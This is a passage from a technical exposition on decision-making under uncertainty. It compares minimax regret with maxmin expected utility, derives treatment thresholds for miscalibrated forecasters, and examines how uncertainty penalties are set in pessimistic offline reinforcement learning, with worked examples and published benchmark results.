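Li and colleagues therefore handle the two problems separately, first limiting the influence of bad training data and then allowing for later change. A single wide set cannot handle both when they require opposite adjustments. Suppose false alarms have raised the recorded failure rate to 0.03, the true rate is 0.01, and the operator thinks it could rise by 0.02 next year. Removing the false alarms first and then adding 0.02 gives an upper end of 0.03, and maxmin expected utility picks Bold. Adding 0.02 to the recorded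 rate gives 0.05, and the rule picks Hedged, which loses 11.3 points a day while the true rate stays at 0.01.

Their method covers linear prediction models, such as logistic regression, with losses that do not grow too fast. For these models, minimizing the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein set in which only the input variables can change is the same as adding a penalty on the size of the model's weights, so choosing the set's radius amounts to choosing the penalty. The algorithm uses outlier-resistant averages at the steps where bad data would do the most harm. Even if an adversary inspects the data and replaces a fraction ε of them, the error in the robust objective is at most proportional to √ε, given enough data. Halving this limit requires cutting the fraction of bad data to a quarter, and collecting more records of the same quality does not help. Li and colleagues point out that DORO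 lacks a comparable guarantee, because nobody has shown that its training algorithm finds the solution to which its theory applies.

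## Setting a decision threshold by minimax regret

An auditor who cannot show that a forecaster is decision calibrated may still be able to bound its error, for instance by establishing that a stated risk is never more than 3 percentage points from the true one. An agent that uses maxmin expected utility would then assume the worst risk within the bound, while an agent that minimises maximum regret would also consider the loss from overestimating the risk. For a yes-or-no decision, minimising maximum regret gives a threshold that is simple to calculate.

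### From an error bound to a threshold

Suppose a doctor uses each patient's predicted risk of a condition to decide whether to treat them. Treating someone who has the condition gains 19 points, and treating someone who does not loses 1. At a true risk of q, treatment is worth 19q − (1 − q) = 20q − 1 points on average, so it is worthwhile when q is above 0.05. In general, this threshold, j\*, is the loss from a needless treatment divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a needed one. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) shows that if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, no other threshold does better than j\*.

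If the forecaster is not calibrated, j\* can do badly when the two costs are very unequal. In one example from the paper, the forecaster is certain that everyone needs treatment, but a share α does not. If a needless treatment costs 99 times as much as a missed case and α is 0.05, treating everyone loses 4 points more per patient than treating nobody.

Rothblum and Yona define a threshold's regret as the gap between its average payoff and that of the best threshold in hindsight. They look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret over all populations and all forecasters whose error is at most α. This threshold depends only on α and j\*, so the doctor can calculate it without patient data.

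The threshold is easiest to derive one patient at a time. If the forecast is v and could be wrong by α in either direction, the true risk lies between v − α (or zero, if that is negative) and v + α. The doctor's maximum regret from not treating is 20(v + α) − 1 points, at the upper end of this range. The maximum regret from treating is 1 − 20(v − α) points, at the lower end, or 1 point if the lower end is zero. The doctor should treat if the first number is larger.

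When v is at least α, the two α terms cancel and the doctor should treat if v is above 0.05. The threshold therefore stays at j\* as long as α is no larger than j\*. When α is larger than j\*, the lower end of the probability range is zero for forecasts near the threshold. A needless treatment still wastes only 1 point, but the possible loss from not treating keeps growing with α. The doctor should then treat if 20(v + α) − 1 is more than 1, which means v is above 2j\* − α.

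With α = 0.07, the threshold is 0.03. A patient with a forecast of 0.03 could have a true risk of 0.10, in which case not treating forgoes 1 point, or a true risk of zero, in which case treating wastes 1 point. A patient with a forecast of 0.04 should receive treatment, although a doctor who trusted the forecast would withhold it. By symmetry, when j\* is close to 1, the threshold rises once α exceeds 1 − j\*.

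| Error bound α | Threshold if α is the maximum error | Its largest regret | Largest regret if the threshold stays at 0.05 | Threshold if α is the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.052 | 0.048 | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.012 |
| 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Treat everyone |
| 0.10 | Treat everyone | 1.0 | 2.0 | Treat everyone |

Rothblum and Yona's formula for maximum calibration error, the largest gap between any stated risk and the observed frequency, gives the same thresholds. But their criterion is based only on the worst case for the whole population. When α is 0.07, every threshold from 0 to 0.03 has the same largest regret of 1, because the forecaster might give everyone a forecast just above the threshold when nobody is at risk. The formula gives the highest of these tied thresholds, and the patient-by-patient calculation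 breaks the tie. For a patient with a forecast of 0.01, not treating forgoes at most 0.6 points, so the doctor should not treat.

The formula for ECE, the average gap, gives a different threshold. When α exceeds j\*, the threshold is 1 + α − α/j\*, which is −0.33 for α = 0.07. The theorem replaces a negative threshold with the lowest possible forecast, while the proof replaces it with zero. If the possible forecasts are closely spaced, the doctor treats nearly everyone under either version.

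The answers differ because a bound on the average lets the errors concentrate in a few patients. With a threshold of 0.03, about 7 per cent of patients could have a forecast of 0.03 and all have the condition, while every other forecast is exact. Missing them would lose 1.37 points per patient across the population, whereas treating everyone wastes at most 1. The threshold also falls from 0.05 to zero as the average error rises from 0.05 to just 0.053. An auditor who confuses the two kinds of error, or measures the average slightly wrongly, could therefore recommend a very different policy.

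In the machine example, choosing Hedged corresponds to treating, and j\* is about 0.037. If the forecasts could be wrong by up to 0.02, minimax regret leaves the threshold at j\*, while maxmin expected utility lowers it to 0.017. If they could be wrong by up to 0.04, minimax regret lowers the threshold to 0.034, and maxmin expected utility never picks Bold.

This advantage depends on the benchmark. The calculation above compares the agent with someone who knows the true failure probability. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) defines regret separately for each state, which compares the agent with someone who knows whether the machine will fail that day. It then minimises the largest expected regret over a probability set. For a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.05, the first benchmark gives largest regrets of 5.5 for Bold and 11.3 for Hedged. The second gives 29.7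 for Bold and 24.2 for Hedged, so the agent picks Hedged, as it would under maxmin expected utility.

### The brain-injury experiment

Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from two trials of the drug tirilazad, covering 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23 per cent of whom died within six months. They predicted these deaths with a logistic regression model fitted to a random 80 per cent of the patients. The model had an AUROC of about 0.8. It was well calibrated on the remaining patients, and for values of j\* between 0.1 and 0.4 it was more useful than treating everyone or nobody.

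They first gave each formula the model's actual error on the test patients in each of 100 random splits of the data. The average-error formula gave a slightly higher payoff than j\*, but the maximum-error formula often gave a lower one. Calibration error was large at high predicted risks because few patients had them, and the maximum-error formula adjusted the threshold for low-risk patients as well. For the same α, the average-error formula is more cautious, but in practice the maximum error is usually much larger than the average.

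The second test used models trained on between 20 and 80 per cent of the data, with α set to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. The adjusted thresholds helped when there was little training data. With more data, the model needed less correction, and a large α made performance much worse. These results are averages over all values of j\* from 0 to 1, so we can't tell from them what would happen at the particular threshold a hospital uses.

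The third test split the patients by whether they had suffered from hypoxia (a lack of oxygen) by the time of admission, which the model did not use as an input. The model was much less well calibrated for those who had. At some values of j\*, using the model for them was worse than ignoring it and treating everyone or nobody. The average-error formula with α = 0.2 almost eliminated this harm. But with that α, the formula treats everyone if j\* is below about 0.17 and nobody if it is above about 0.83, so the model can't cause harm at those values because it isn't used.

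### Errors that cancel

Minimax regret is less sensitive than maximin to errors that change every action's payoff by the same amount in one state. Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that an insurer pays 200 points after any failure of the machine. The failure payoffs become −300 for Bold, 100 for Hedged and 240 for Safe. Hedged's worst payoff is now 60 and Safe's is still 40, so maximin switches from Safe to Hedged. The best payoff in the failure state also rises by 200, so the regrets don't change and minimax regret still picks Safe. The ranking by expected utility doesn't change either. In the fire that left maximin unable to rank the actions, every action has a regret of zero.

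This is useful when the shared part of the payoff is hard to estimate. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives the example of planning British power stations without knowing whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. Building the hydrogen network would be expensive whichever power stations the planners chose. If they minimised the largest total cost, that expense would influence their choice, but they could leave it out if they minimised regret.

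Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, with each cost drawn from between 0 and 1. Minimising the largest cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret gave 0.329. Someone who knew the probabilities and minimised expected cost would average 0.325, so minimax regret closes about four fifths of the gap between the first rule and this optimum.

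Regret can be more sensitive than maximin to errors that are not shared across actions, because these errors do not cancel. If every payoff may be wrong by up to e, an action's worst payoff can be wrong by at most e, but its largest regret can be wrong by up to 2e because regret is the difference between two payoffs.

### Options that nobody chooses

Regret is measured against the best payoff available in each state, so adding an option can change the regret of all the others. Suppose the machine's maker adds an Overdrive setting that pays 250 in the normal state, 0 in the strained state and −1,000 in a failure.

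| Action | Regret if normal | Regret if strained | Regret if failure | Largest regret | Largest regret without Overdrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 150 | 30 | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Hedged | 170 | 0 | 140 | 170 | 140 |
| Safe | 210 | 20 | 0 | 210 | 60 |
| Overdrive | 0 | 60 | 1,040 | 1,040 | – |

When Overdrive is available, minimax regret switches from Safe to Hedged, although it never picks Overdrive itself. Overdrive has an expected utility of 215 on the estimated probabilities, so an agent might have reason to consider it. But the same switch happens if Overdrive loses 3,000 points in both the strained and failure states, which lowers its expected utility to −75. Only Overdrive's payoff in the normal state affects the switch, and any value above 180 is enough to move the choice away from Safe. At 700, the choice moves to Bold.

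Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is the single best in some scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable extra option. In one of their examples, the planner approves projects X and Y when Z is unavailable, but only Y when Z is available. They warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this. The risk is practical because Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret to decide each year which reinforcements to the electricity network to start.

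They also prove that, under mild conditions, a regret-based rule can be independent of unchosen options only if it is equivalent to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. Measuring regret from the median option instead of the best one reduces the effect of adding an extreme option. In the machine example, this version picks Hedged whether or not Overdrive is available.

*Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) points out that adding an option that is worse than another in every state cannot change the other options' regrets. Someone choosing between lottery tickets, for example, can ignore the option of burning the money. More generally, a new option changes the other options' regrets only if it sets a new best payoff in at least one state. An auditor can therefore list the option with the best payoff in each state and check that it is available and that its payoff is right.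 No third option can affect a choice between only two actions, such as treating or not treating, but one might if the doctor can also order another test.

Maximin does not have this weakness, but it lacks the protection against shared errors. Work on the trade-off goes back to *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), which compared such rules by the axioms they satisfy. One axiom, which TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call bonus invariance, is that adding a constant to every payoff in one state should not change the choice. Maximin violates it. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows that, given some basic axioms, maximin is the only rule that ignores all added options and is unaffected by unavoidable risks that are the same in every state. Minimax regret is the only one that ignores added options that are never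 uniquely best and is unaffected by unavoidable risks that differ between states.

Some defenders of minimax regret accept its dependence on the menu of options. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, Manski (2008) replies that Chernoff never showed that this dependence makes decisions worse. Manski argues that an agent wants a good result from the options it actually has, and need not care whether its choice is consistent with those it would make from other menus. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) treats this dependence as a mark of ambiguity, the condition of someone who has no single set of probabilities.

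Manski's reply is reasonable when the menu is fixed and the payoffs are right. If Overdrive exists, an agent that plays Safe could miss out on 210 points. The reply is weaker for an agent that finds its options by searching, because the choice can then depend on how long it searched. The reply also does not help if the payoff of an unchosen option is wrong, because an agent that never uses Overdrive never collects the data that would correct an estimate of 250.

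### Judging a rule by its largest regret

An analyst can also use regret to evaluate a decision rule that does not minimise it. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, does this for what he calls as-if optimisation, in which someone estimates a quantity and then acts as if the estimate were exact. For a choice between two actions, the regret in a given state is the probability of choosing the wrong one times the loss from doing so. The analyst calculates this regret for a grid of possible states, by simulation if necessary, and takes the largest value.

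Suppose the agent chooses between Bold and Hedged after 100 days of data. If it treats the recorded failure rate as exact, it chooses Bold after three or fewer failures. When the true rate is 0.054, there is about a 21 per cent chance of so few failures, and Bold loses 7.2 points a day relative to Hedged, so the regret is about 1.5 points a day. No other failure rate gives a higher regret.

| Failures allowed before choosing Hedged | Largest regret, accurate log | Largest regret, log may miss up to half of failures |
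|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.8 |

A conventional significance test does much worse if the log is accurate. Suppose an agent chose Bold only after rejecting, at the 5 per cent level, the hypothesis that Hedged is at least as good. It would need a record with no failures, and its largest regret would be 7.3. The test limits the probability of one kind of mistake, but its threshold doesn't depend on how much is lost from each kind. Manski describes similar results from work with Aleksey Tetenov on medical trials, where choosing the treatment with the better average result always came much closer to the best possible outcome than following common tests did.

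Manski's main recommendation is to calculate regret over every state the decision maker considers possible, not only those the model allows. For example, if the log may miss up to half of all failures (last column of the table), the largest regret from trusting the recorded rate rises from 1.5 to 7.8. Allowing only one failure reduces it to 4.3. Manski contrasts this with research on robust decisions, which typically starts from a model and considers only a neighbourhood around it. That neighbourhood may leave out states the decision maker believes are possible, as would a narrow set of probabilities around the faulty log's recorded rate.

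If a rule's maximum regret is small, the rule performs close to the best choice in every state considered, as *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) notes. Maximin does not guarantee this. In the machine example, Safe has the highest worst-case payoff, but it falls 60 points short of the best choice in the normal state.

In *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, Stoye (2012) examined how minimax regret rules change when the data are less informative than they seem. For example, patients may drop out of a trial selectively or differ from those the doctor will later treat. Small problems like these leave the rule unchanged, just as the doctor's threshold stays at 0.05 until α exceeds 0.05. The rule also ignores any patient characteristic whose effect is small enough. This stability makes the choice less sensitive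 to minor errors in the analyst's assumptions, but the agent also misses small improvements.

Larger departures can make data useless or leave the choice undetermined. Tetenov (2017), in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, cites an earlier result of Stoye's for continuous patient characteristics such as weight. If the treatment effect can differ in any way from one weight to the next, a larger trial does not reduce the maximum regret, because results at one weight give no information about any other. Data become useful again under stronger assumptions about how the effect varies.

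Montiel Olea and colleagues found a different problem with minimax regret. When even unlimited data would leave a wide range of possible effects, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and all of them choose at random for at least some data. In the doctor's problem, either choice for a patient with a forecast of 0.03 and an α of 0.07 could lead to 1 point of regret, but flipping a coin limits the expected regret to half a point. Rothblum and Yona consider only fixed thresholds, which don't allow randomising.

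Many organisations would find it hard to justify deciding by coin flip, so Montiel Olea and colleagues identify the minimax regret rule that randomises least often. In their example of a country deciding whether to adopt a policy tested elsewhere, this rule randomises only if the estimated range for the policy's effect includes both benefit and harm. Other minimax regret rules can yield meaningfully different policy choices from the same data, so an operator has to specify which rule the agent should use.

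## Setting the penalty in pessimistic offline reinforcement learning

The doctor's threshold needed one error bound for every forecast. A program that learns from a fixed log needs a separate bound for each action in each state, because the log may hold thousands of examples of some actions and none of others. Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning subtracts these bounds from the estimated values as penalties. The agent may choose an action that looks good only by chance if the penalty is too small, and it stays close to the behaviour in the log if the penalty is too large.

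### The algorithm and its guarantee

The version with the clearest guarantee is pessimistic value iteration, which Jin and colleagues proposed. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, set it out in a survey of the theory. The algorithm plans backwards from the last step:

1. Set the value of everything after the last step to zero.
2. For each entry in the log, add the recorded reward to the value of the state that followed. Fit a function that predicts this total for any state and action.
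3. Subtract a penalty from each prediction, equal to its error bar.
4. In every state, pick the action with the highest penalised value. Use that value when repeating steps 2 to 4 for the step before.

The fit in step 2 estimates rewards and transitions (how the environment moves from state to state) together. Other versions estimate the transitions explicitly. One of them keeps every model of the environment that fits the log about as well as the best one. It then picks the policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) with the highest worst-case value across these models. This is maxmin expected utility, with the data determining the set of models.

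The guarantee requires valid penalties. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* defines penalties as valid if, with high probability, they are at least as large as the errors for all state-action pairs at once, including pairs that never appear in the log.

The proof is short for a single-step problem. If the penalties are valid, every action's true value is at least its penalised value. The agent chose the action with the highest penalised value, so that action's true value is at least the best action's penalised value. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best action's true value and its penalised value. This gap is at most twice the best action's penalty, because the estimate may be too low by as much as the penalty, and the agent then subtracts the penalty from it. The bound doesn't depend on uncertainty about the other actions.

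The same argument works with any other action in place of the best one. If the log contains little data on the best action, the agent still does nearly as well as the best of the actions that the log covers well.

An agent without a penalty has no protection against overestimates. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a bound on the loss from maximising an estimate instead of the true value. One part of the bound is small if at least one good option is not greatly underestimated. The other part is the largest overestimate of any option, so one large overestimate among thousands can be enough to cause a large loss, as in the optimizer's curse.

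### When the penalty is too small

Suppose an agent has one well-tested action worth 1.0, which it estimates correctly and penalizes by 0.1. It also has a hundred barely tested actions, each worth 0, and its estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of these hundred estimates will be about 2.5, so an agent without penalties almost always picks a worthless action.

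With a penalty of three standard deviations, the luckiest worthless action scores about −0.5, below the good action's 0.9. But if the agent reports only half the true standard deviation, the penalty for these actions falls from 3 to 1.5. The luckiest one then scores about 1.0, and the agent usually chooses it.

| Barely tested actions | Chance of a worthless choice, no penalty | Standard deviation correct | Standard deviation halved |
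|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0.05% | 8% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 0.5% | 56% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 38% | Nearly 100% |

With thousands of actions, a penalty of three standard deviations no longer covers all the errors at once, even if the standard deviation is correct. The penalties in Jiang and Xie's bounds therefore grow with the number of candidate policies and value functions, but slowly, as the square root of a logarithm.

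The multiplier of three also magnifies mistakes in the reported standard deviation, so an error of 0.5 changes an action's score by 1.5. If the agent understates every standard deviation by the same proportion, a higher multiplier can compensate. With a multiplier of six, the penalty for the barely tested actions would be 3 again, and the good action would still have the highest score by a wide margin.

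A higher multiplier doesn't help when the agent badly underestimates its uncertainty about only a few actions. Suppose it reports the correct standard deviation for 99 of the barely tested actions but mistakenly reports zero for the last one. No multiplier can penalise that action, and its estimate beats the good action's score of 0.9 about 18 per cent of the time. Doubling the multiplier raises this to 21 per cent, because it lowers the good action's score but not the other's. Before raising the multiplier, an auditor should look for unfamiliar actions with suspiciously small penalties.

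### How errors build up over many steps

In most applications the agent makes a long series of choices, and each value estimate depends on estimates for later steps. A discount factor γ makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. If the error at each step is at most e, the total error can reach e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to 1.

Jiang and Xie show more exactly that the error in a policy's estimated value equals the average one-step error over the states and actions the policy would visit, divided by 1 − γ. A learner can therefore be very accurate on its logged data and still badly misjudge a policy that would mostly visit other states and actions. If no state-action pair is more than ten times as frequent under the policy as in the log, the learner may need ten times as much data for the same accuracy.

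With valid penalties, the loss is at most twice the discounted sum of the penalties that the best policy would incur. If every such penalty is 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 20 points, which is a fairly weak guarantee when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the highest possible total is 100. Reducing the bound to 2 points would take penalties of 0.01, and therefore a hundred times as much data, because error bars shrink with the square root of the sample size.

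Early mistakes can also take the agent to states that the log doesn't cover. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, note that small deviations from the best policy can propagate and amplify in this way. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance at each step of leaving the familiar states, and never returns once it has left. On average, it spends about half a step in unfamiliar states over a 10-step task and about 37 steps over a 100-step task, a roughly seventyfold increase for a task ten times longer.

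According to Yin and colleagues, a learner can find the optimal value accurately if the log covers everything one optimal policy would do, and this is arguably the weakest condition that allows it. Without the penalty, the standard guarantees require the log to cover every candidate policy. Steier (2025) concludes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that if the log doesn't cover the target policy at all, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

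Subtracting a penalty at every step can also be too cautious. Suppose the errors at ten steps are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ten penalties of three standard deviations add up to 3, but three standard deviations of the total error is about 0.95. Jiang and Xie describe an alternative that places a single lower bound on the value of the whole policy. It works with weaker data coverage, but requires a harder optimisation that researchers have struggled to solve reliably with neural networks.

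Some errors don't shrink with more data, however carefully the agent subtracts its penalties. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in which a standard method of fitting values step by step diverges even though the data are unlimited and the class of functions contains the correct answer. An error bar that allows only for sampling noise would shrink to zero in this case, even though the estimate goes to infinity. The method also needs the class to contain the correct answer to every intermediate fit. A larger class can make this requirement harder to meet, because it adds functions that can serve as targets for the next fit.

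### Ensembles as error bars

Linear models have an error bar with a proven guarantee. It is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is a list of numbers describing a state and action, and the matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the entries in the log. When each pair of state and action has its own entry in φ, this is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of examples of that pair, like the penalty in the machine example. For neural networks, people often use the output of the last hidden layer as φ as a shortcut, but Jiang and Xie point out that the guarantee then no longer holds.

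Many developers instead use an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks' estimates tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so the agent can subtract a multiple of the estimates' standard deviation from their average.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found a flaw in the usual way of applying the penalty. At every training step, most methods calculate one penalised value for the next state and train all the networks towards it. The penalties then spread between states through the fitted function, which can turn a penalty into a bonus. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to data, pulling one end down can push the other end up.

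Suppose the networks' standard deviation is 1 for action A and 3 for action B, and the estimate for A includes the estimate for B with a weight of −0.5. With shared targets, the penalty for A is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, which is a bonus. If each network learns from its own unpenalised estimates, the agent calculates the standard deviation only after the errors have combined. If the errors are unrelated, the standard deviation for A is √(1² + 0.5² × 3²) ≈ 1.8. A standard deviation can't be negative, so this penalty can't become a bonus.

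Ghasemipour and colleagues proved this for idealised, infinitely wide networks, then used linear models to test how easily the problem arises. They generated random logs of five episodes with five steps each, using 30 numbers to describe each state and another 30 to describe each action. They repeated the simulation with 1,000 random seeds and discarded the runs in which the values might diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, the term meant as a penalty was a bonus for at least one state and action. Because the models had to extrapolate a great deal from only 25 entries of 60 numbers each, the result doesn't indicate how often the flaw affects larger datasets.

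Their benchmark tests suggest that the flaw can matter in practice. In one group of tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must learn to cross a maze from a log of undirected runs and is rewarded only at the goal. Agents with shared targets failed completely, whether they had 4 networks or 64. The table gives normalised scores for agents with independent targets and for two established methods, CQL and IQL.

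| Maze task | CQL | IQL | Independent targets, 4 networks | Independent targets, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, first log | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, more diverse log | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, first log | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, more diverse log | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The code for the agents that failed differed by only two lines from the code for those with the highest scores. Results were less uniform on easier walking and running tasks. With 4 networks, one kind of shared target did as well as independent targets, while another did worse than using no ensemble. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights use less computation, but they were unreliable in the mazes.

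The highest scores also depended on tuning. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried penalties of four and eight standard deviations, along with several strengths of an extra penalty like CQL's. The table gives the best combination for each task. The extra penalty was necessary for some narrow logs, such as those containing only expert behaviour. Without examples of bad actions, the networks have no basis for predicting that other actions are worse.

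Independent targets guarantee only that the penalised value is below the ensemble's average, which may be higher than the true value. All the networks learn from the same log, so they can all have the same error. Suppose the machine's true failure probability is 0.05 but the faulty logger misses half of all failures. Bold then appears to be worth 78.7 points a day instead of 63.7, and Hedged 73.7 instead of 69.2. Suppose also that each action's penalty is 100 divided by the square root of the number of days it was logged. The agent switches to Bold, the worse action, once the log contains more than about 400 days of Bold and a very long record of Hedged.

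### Subtracting a rough estimate

In *Dealing with the Unknown*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested whether subtracting an approximate uncertainty estimate helps a learner that is already pessimistic. They started from CQL, which lowers the values of the actions the agent would take relative to the actions in the log. One variant also subtracted the disagreement among several models of the environment, and another also subtracted a term based on how often similar states and actions appeared in the log.

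In simulations of a hopping robot and a walking robot, both variants earned less reward than unmodified CQL. The count-based variant wasn't pessimistic enough for the hopper and was too pessimistic for the walker. Li and colleagues conclude that direct subtraction requires a very accurate uncertainty estimate and a carefully chosen multiplier. Their own algorithm, PessORL, uses the uncertainty estimate only to decide which unfamiliar states' values to lower during training, and it did better than either variant. Both variants still did better than an older method, BEAR, but Li and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to CQL. The comparison covered only two tasks with three random seeds each, so it is better evidence that rough estimates can do harm than that they usually do harm.

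*Pessimistic Bootstrapping* reports a more favourable result for direct subtraction. Its algorithm, PBRL, averaged 74.4 over 15 walking and running tasks with five seeds each, compared with 67.4 for CQL. Penalising only the estimates for logged transitions was not enough, because the networks never trained on the unfamiliar actions the agent might choose. PBRL therefore also takes logged states, pairs them with actions the current policy would choose, and trains each network towards its own estimate minus a penalty. The penalty for these actions starts large and shrinks as the networks improve. Training the networks to value all such actions at zero made the agent too pessimistic.

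The researchers also checked the uncertainty estimates in the walking task. The networks disagreed least about logged actions, slightly more about actions with a little added noise, and much more about random actions. This is the right order, but the guarantee also requires each penalty to be large enough to cover the error. For transitions in the log, the best multipliers were between 0.0001 and 0.01 standard deviations, far below the four or eight that Ghasemipour and colleagues used when choosing actions. The two multipliers serve different purposes, but the researchers judged both by the agent's score, not by how often the penalty covered the error.

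### When the penalty is too large

Suppose the machine's log consists almost entirely of Safe days, which are always worth 40 points, and the agent is deciding whether to switch to Hedged. The original penalty on Hedged is 100 divided by the square root of the number of Hedged days in the log. If Hedged's average is close to its true value of 76.4, the agent will switch if the log contains at least 8 Hedged days. If the penalty is ten times too large, the agent needs at least 755 Hedged days. An offline agent can't collect those days itself, so it may keep choosing Safe and lose 36.4 points a day indefinitely.

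Some methods penalise any departure from the logged behaviour without estimating uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming the maximum possible uncertainty about every action, no matter how often it appears in the log. The penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulates, so even unlimited data may not lead the agent to the best policy. In their formulation, the agent copies the log whenever the penalty's strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a strength of 0.01 is enough.

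Pessimistic learners sometimes do worse than imitation, which ignores rewards and reproduces the logged behaviour. Li and colleagues compared their algorithm with imitation and with TD3, an ordinary learner without pessimism. The table shows normalised scores for two simulated robots.

| Robot and log | Imitation | TD3 | CQL | PessORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, expert | 94.2 | −1.4 | 80.2 | 71.3 |
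| Half-cheetah, medium | 35.8 | 24.6 | 48.7 | 49.2 |
| Half-cheetah, random | 2.3 | 28.0 | 26.6 | 28.6 |
| Walker, expert | 60.7 | −1.0 | 105.6 | 109.4 |
| Walker, medium | 13.1 | 4.9 | 70.7 | 76.0 |
| Walker, random | 2.1 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Imitation beat PessORL on four of the eight logs that contained expert behaviour, and beat CQL on five. Li and colleagues attribute this to overly conservative value estimates. This is probably only part of the explanation, because a learner that always avoided unfamiliar actions would stay close to the expert. The learner may also be misjudging the actions that are in the log.

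With a fixed multiplier, PessORL became so conservative that the learned policies failed. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the multiplier automatically during training, raising it only when values outside the logged data exceeded those inside it by more than a set margin. The operator still has to choose that margin, and Li and colleagues used different margins for different robots.

### When pessimism is worth its cost

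The earlier example favoured pessimism because every barely tested action was worthless. Suppose instead that one of the hundred is worth 3.0, though the agent doesn't know which. The table compares three penalty strengths, all with correct standard deviations. The last column assumes a 60 per cent chance that the valuable action exists.

| Penalty | Average payoff if all are worthless | If one is worth 3.0 | With a 60% chance of the valuable action |
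|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 2.03 | 1.22 |
| Half | 0.49 | 2.04 | 1.42 |
| Full | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

The full penalty gives a higher average payoff than no penalty unless the valuable action is at least 60 per cent likely to exist. At 60 per cent, half the penalty does better than the full penalty or none. The right strength therefore depends on how often unfamiliar actions are good, which the log doesn't directly record. Anyone who sets the penalty is judging this probability, even if they never state it.

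Buckman and colleagues argue that unfamiliar policies are usually bad. They expect most real tasks to have an enormous number of bad policies and few good ones, with too little data to evaluate most of them. An agent without a penalty will then overestimate several policies and probably pick a bad one. The argument is plausible for robot control, where most sequences of movements lead to a fall. It is less convincing when people have already removed the poor options, as when an agent chooses among a few approved medical treatments.

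Buckman and colleagues also derive a bound for penalties of intermediate strength. If α is the strength, from 0 to 1, the loss relative to a good policy is at most (1 + α) times the uncertainty about that policy plus (1 − α) times the largest uncertainty about any policy. If these uncertainties are 0.1 and 3, the bound falls from 3.1 with no penalty to 0.2 with the full penalty. The bound is always lowest at full strength, because the largest uncertainty can't be smaller than the good policy's. They also state that the best strength generally lies between the extremes. This is consistent with the bound, which describes the worst case, because a weaker penalty may give the best average result, as in the table.

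In their experiments, the value of pessimism depended on the behaviour recorded in the log. They tested agents on four small video games, using logs of 500,000 transitions generated by behaviour that ranged from nearly optimal to random. The agent without a penalty did well when the logged behaviour was exploratory but poorly when it was nearly optimal, because that log contained few examples of mistakes. The pessimistic agent copied good behaviour when the log contained it and improved on it somewhat when the log was more varied. In the game Freeway, however, it barely improved on imitation at intermediate levels of randomness, while the agent without a penalty was nearly optimal.

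The pessimistic agent in the video games penalised departures from the log, so these results may understate what a good uncertainty estimate could achieve. In a simple grid world, where Buckman and colleagues could calculate the uncertainty directly, a penalty based on it outperformed all the other approaches. The scores from Li and colleagues broadly fit this pattern. On the random logs, TD3 was close to the pessimistic learners for the half-cheetah and ahead of them for the walker, but it was far behind them on the expert and medium logs.

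High scores on expert logs are weak evidence that a pessimistic learner has estimated values well. Suppose the operators chose Hedged on every day in a log, and every reward was wrongly recorded as zero. A learner with a large penalty for unfamiliar actions will still choose Hedged. It chooses well because it copies the operators, and it would copy a bad choice too. Comparing its score with that of an agent that only imitates the log shows how much the value estimates contribute.

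An operator who is more concerned about missed opportunities could apply pessimism to regret instead of payoff. Jiang and Xie point out that maximising payoff and minimising regret are equivalent when the environment is known but can lead to different choices under pessimism.

### Checking the penalty before deployment

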